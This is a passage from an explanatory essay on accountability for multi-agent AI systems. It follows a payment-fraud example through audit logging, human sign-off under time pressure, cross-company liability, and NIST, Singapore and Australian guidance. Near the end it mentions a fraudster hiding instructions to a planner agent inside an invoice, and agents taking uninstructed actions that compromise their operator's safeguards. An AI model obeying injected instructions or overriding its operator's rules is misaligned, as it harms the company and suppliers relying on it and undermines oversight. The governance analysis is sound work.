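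Chain depth can be misleading on its own, because a company could raise it by adding layers of delegation even if auditors still couldn't trace most actions to a person. Nian and colleagues use it only to diagnose problems, while completeness is one of their conditions for calling a system auditable. Neither figure reflects the size of a payment. A log could also score 100% for completeness without mentioning the engineer who changed the checkers, because she did not ask for this payment or carry out any part of it.

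Delay is a weak reason for keeping poor records. Aegis, a program developed by Nian and colleagues, intercepts each action before an agent carries it out, compares it with the rules and writes a signed record. In their tests, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, it would hold up about five of the company's 400 daily payments by mistake. However, Aegis reliably records only what carried out each action, not the whole chain behind it. The results also come from the program's own developers, who have not yet tried a complete audit on a working system.

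### When a signature stops meaning anything

The company's records list the employee who signs off the payments as their approver, although he has only 72 seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that approvals like his can become meaningless even if everyone follows the procedure and all the software works as designed.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that a responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Here, the employee has the authority to release the money but not the time to understand the proposal, which came from a planner without that authority. They compare the rate at which decisions arrive, *G*, with the rate at which a person can properly check them, *H*. If a proper check takes six minutes, the employee can do 80 in his eight-hour day. *G* is then five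 times *H*, and he has to rely on the checkers' approvals for most of what he signs.

Adding a third checker might make this worse, because the employee would have one more approval to look at and no more time to open the invoice. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore think extra automated checks bring on the vacuum sooner. They offer no measurements, and their argument is about who understands a decision, not how many decisions are wrong. A good third checker could prevent a lot of fraud and still leave the employee less able to explain any particular payment.

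Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* makes a similar point about medicine. If an AI system lets a hospital process many more scans, the clinician is still nominally responsible for each one but has less opportunity to exercise that responsibility.

Romanchuk and Bondar give companies three options. A company can slow the work down, which here would mean making only 80 payments a day unless it hired four more reviewers. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the whole system. Or it can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation. They acknowledge that the last option leaves nobody personally responsible for individual decisions, and that every solution has a drawback.

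Suppose the company chooses batch ownership and makes the employee responsible for each day's payments as a whole. He now checks a random sample of 80 instead of signing each payment, and he can halt the batch if he finds a problem. If two of the 400 payments are fraudulent, his sample has a 36% chance of including at least one of them. He can explain how he chose the sample, how much fraud the company expects to miss and who accepted that risk. But he probably cannot tell a supplier why its money went to a fraudster, because he probably never saw that payment.

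The supplier therefore loses a named person who approved its payment. This loss is smaller than it seems, because someone who had only 72 seconds could not have explained much either. A more serious problem is that batch ownership could hide individual misconduct. If an employee deliberately lets an accomplice's invoice through, a record that names only the batch owner will not identify him. The company should therefore still record who examined each payment in the sample. The batch owner also needs the power to slow the work or demand more staff. Otherwise he will be a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors in any of the 400 payments despite having little control over how they were checked.

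As a compromise, the company could check the 40 largest payments individually, which takes four hours, and spend the other four hours on a sample of 40 from the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sorting decisions by risk in this way. It also suggests adding known errors to the queue and comparing how many the reviewers catch with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. This would give the company evidence of how many payments its staff can check, which Romanchuk and Bondar's theory does not provide.

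### Agents that belong to different companies

So far, one company has run all the agents. Suppose a supplier's billing agent now agrees payment dates with the planner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls the original single-company arrangement singular governance. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents deal with unknown parties and no central body governs them.

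The framework identifies who can use each safeguard. A company that runs every agent can log and suspend them all. Under federated governance, a company can suspend only its own agents and needs agreements with the other companies for everything else. In an open environment, it has to treat every request as untrustworthy and restrict what its own agents can do.

Disputes between companies are harder to investigate because each has only its own records. The framework recommends identities that every participant can verify and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company would sign the record of what its own agents did. The signature would commit the company to that version of events, though it would not prove that the record was true.

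The agents may also understand the same word differently. The supplier's agent might mark a payment "authorised" when the two sides have agreed on a date, while the planner takes the word to mean that the company can send the money. Once the company has paid, it can get the money back only with the supplier's cooperation or through a legal process. The framework therefore suggests that companies agree on definitions, require a person to approve large commitments, allow time for cancellation and choose an arbitrator in advance.

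These are sensible precautions, but the framework lists them as options and does not test how well they work together. The framework's consultations with companies in several industries also found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately built systems of connected agents. A contract usually protects only those who sign it, so a small supplier that sends its invoices by post might have no right to see the shared log, even if the fraud involved its money.

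Knowing who owns each agent does not settle who should answer for its actions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks studying agents with known owners in a live laboratory. They concluded that the agents' behaviour raised unresolved questions about accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm.

In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that current liability rules make this worse because they assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. Suppose the planner comes from company X. While processing an invoice, it chooses a checker from company Y, which consults a bank-details service from company Z, and no person chose that combination.

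Srinivasan thinks three familiar legal approaches would be hard to apply to this case. American product liability law covers manufacturers that build products from other companies' components, but it assumes that someone chose the components in advance, so it is unclear whether X "assembled" a product whose parts its planner selected by itself. The rule that employers answer for their employees requires a principal, who may be hard to identify once agents delegate across companies. To divide the blame among X, Y and Z, a court needs to know what passed between their agents, which most systems do not record well enough.

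She also says that California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy does not specify which of several companies it applies to. That seems too pessimistic, because the ban would bar all three companies from using that excuse if each had developed, modified or used the AI. The law leaves open how they should share the loss.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to decide how companies share liability. She suggests three possible rules, which would have different effects on a supplier that lost £18,000:

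- **Joint and several liability:** the supplier could recover the whole £18,000 from any company found liable, and the companies would then settle up among themselves.
- **Proportional fault:** each company would pay for its own share, so the supplier would bear the risk that one of them could not pay. A court would also need to establish the shares, and even the best automated methods often choose the wrong step in a log.
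- **A presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent:** X would bear primary responsibility unless it could show that it should not.

Joint and several liability is best for the supplier. The presumption is simple, but it could fall on the wrong company. In the payment example, the company using the software chose the approval rule, and X could have done little about the rule unless X had designed or recommended it. Srinivasan's proposed log would also leave out the rule, because nobody passed it from one agent to another.

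### What governments have published

Official work on AI agents is still mostly voluntary guidance. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agent identity as a priority. That month it also published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes adapting existing security standards to identify agents and control what they may do. One of these standards is OAuth, which lets a program act for someone with a limited digital pass instead of that person's password.

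NIST's paper describes the software at the level of agents. NIST proposes that companies distinguish agents from human users, control each agent's permissions and link its actions to its identity. But it also asks how to trace those actions back to a human who authorised them. NIST therefore uses the agent description for record-keeping, and the records could help a court that accepts the tool view find the right person. The project will at first cover only agents inside organisations, not outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the company control its planner but not deal with an unknown billing agent.

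Progress has been fairly slow. Galluzzo (2026) says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November, that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The project to demonstrate these methods was still at the planning stage. NIST has also started a series of blog posts on agent identity, and the second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), came out in October. Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified way to identify its own AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

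*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include training staff to respond, monitoring agents, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. Most of these practices are close to the system description, because they cover staff, procedures and outside bodies as well as software.

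However, the guidance defines incidents at the agent level. An incident occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's rules or safeguards. The payment fraud would probably not qualify, because each checker did what its instructions required. It would not qualify even if a fraudster had hidden instructions to the planner in an invoice, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. A company that reviewed only incidents of this kind could fail to examine its own approval rule.

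Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among guidance for single agents and cites it to support giving agents their own place in a company's system for managing identities and permissions. In that respect, Singapore has adopted the agent description, as NIST has. The Australian framework is the closest to a full system description, although the government that paid for it has not committed to following it.

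### Using several levels at once

Since each description misses something, a company could use all three. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combination of this kind for applications that use language models. It reviews 122 studies and divides accountability into four layers: where the information came from, how the application works, how people oversee it, and how the organisation governs it and puts mistakes right. It also distinguishes between those who supply the model, those who build an application around it, those who put it to use, and those who oversee it.

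In the payment example, the first layer would show which invoice and model the planner used, and the second would show that one approval was enough. The third would show that the employee had 72 seconds, and the fourth would show the supplier where to complain. Together they would explain the fraud much better than any one alone. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their proposal as a synthesis of earlier research and have not tested it. They also found that the studies often called for human oversight without specifying who should review what, or whether that person could overrule the system.

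Combining levels means more records and reviews, which take up staff time, and Novelli and colleagues warned that procedures can pile up without helping anyone. The levels can also require conflicting actions. An engineer who wants to prevent another fraud may correct the checker immediately, while a reviewer needs the faulty version to find out what happened. The engineer should suspend the checker and save a copy before changing it.

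The main danger is that companies will switch to whichever description suits them. A vendor might advertise its checker as an autonomous agent that needs no supervision. When a customer sues, the vendor might call it a simple tool that the customer set up badly. If a regulator asks about the design, the vendor might say the harm came from a complex system and was nobody's fault. Each statement could be partly true, but together they would let the vendor take credit for the checker's independence and avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

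Several parties can do the same thing without planning to. Romanchuk and Bondar describe investigations in which a reviewer points to the automated checks, but the checks rely on what an agent reported about its own work. At the payment company, the employee could blame the checkers, their vendor could blame the approval rule, and the manager could say that the rule was safe until the engineer changed the checkers. All three explanations would be accurate, but the supplier still wouldn't know who would return its money.

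Companies can make this harder by deciding in advance who answers which question. The payment company could promise to compensate suppliers first and recover the money from its vendors later. Its contracts could require each vendor to hand over its logs, whatever the vendor thinks caused the loss. The head of payments could be responsible for explaining the approval rule, and the engineer for explaining any change to the checkers. A vendor might owe less if it showed that its checker had worked as promised, but it would still have to help with the investigation.

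A court or regulator could also hold companies to their earlier descriptions. If a vendor told customers that its checker could work unsupervised, the vendor should have to explain why a customer was wrong to leave it unsupervised. The vendor may have a good answer, such as a clear warning about new bank accounts, but it should have to produce that warning and not just start calling the checker a tool.
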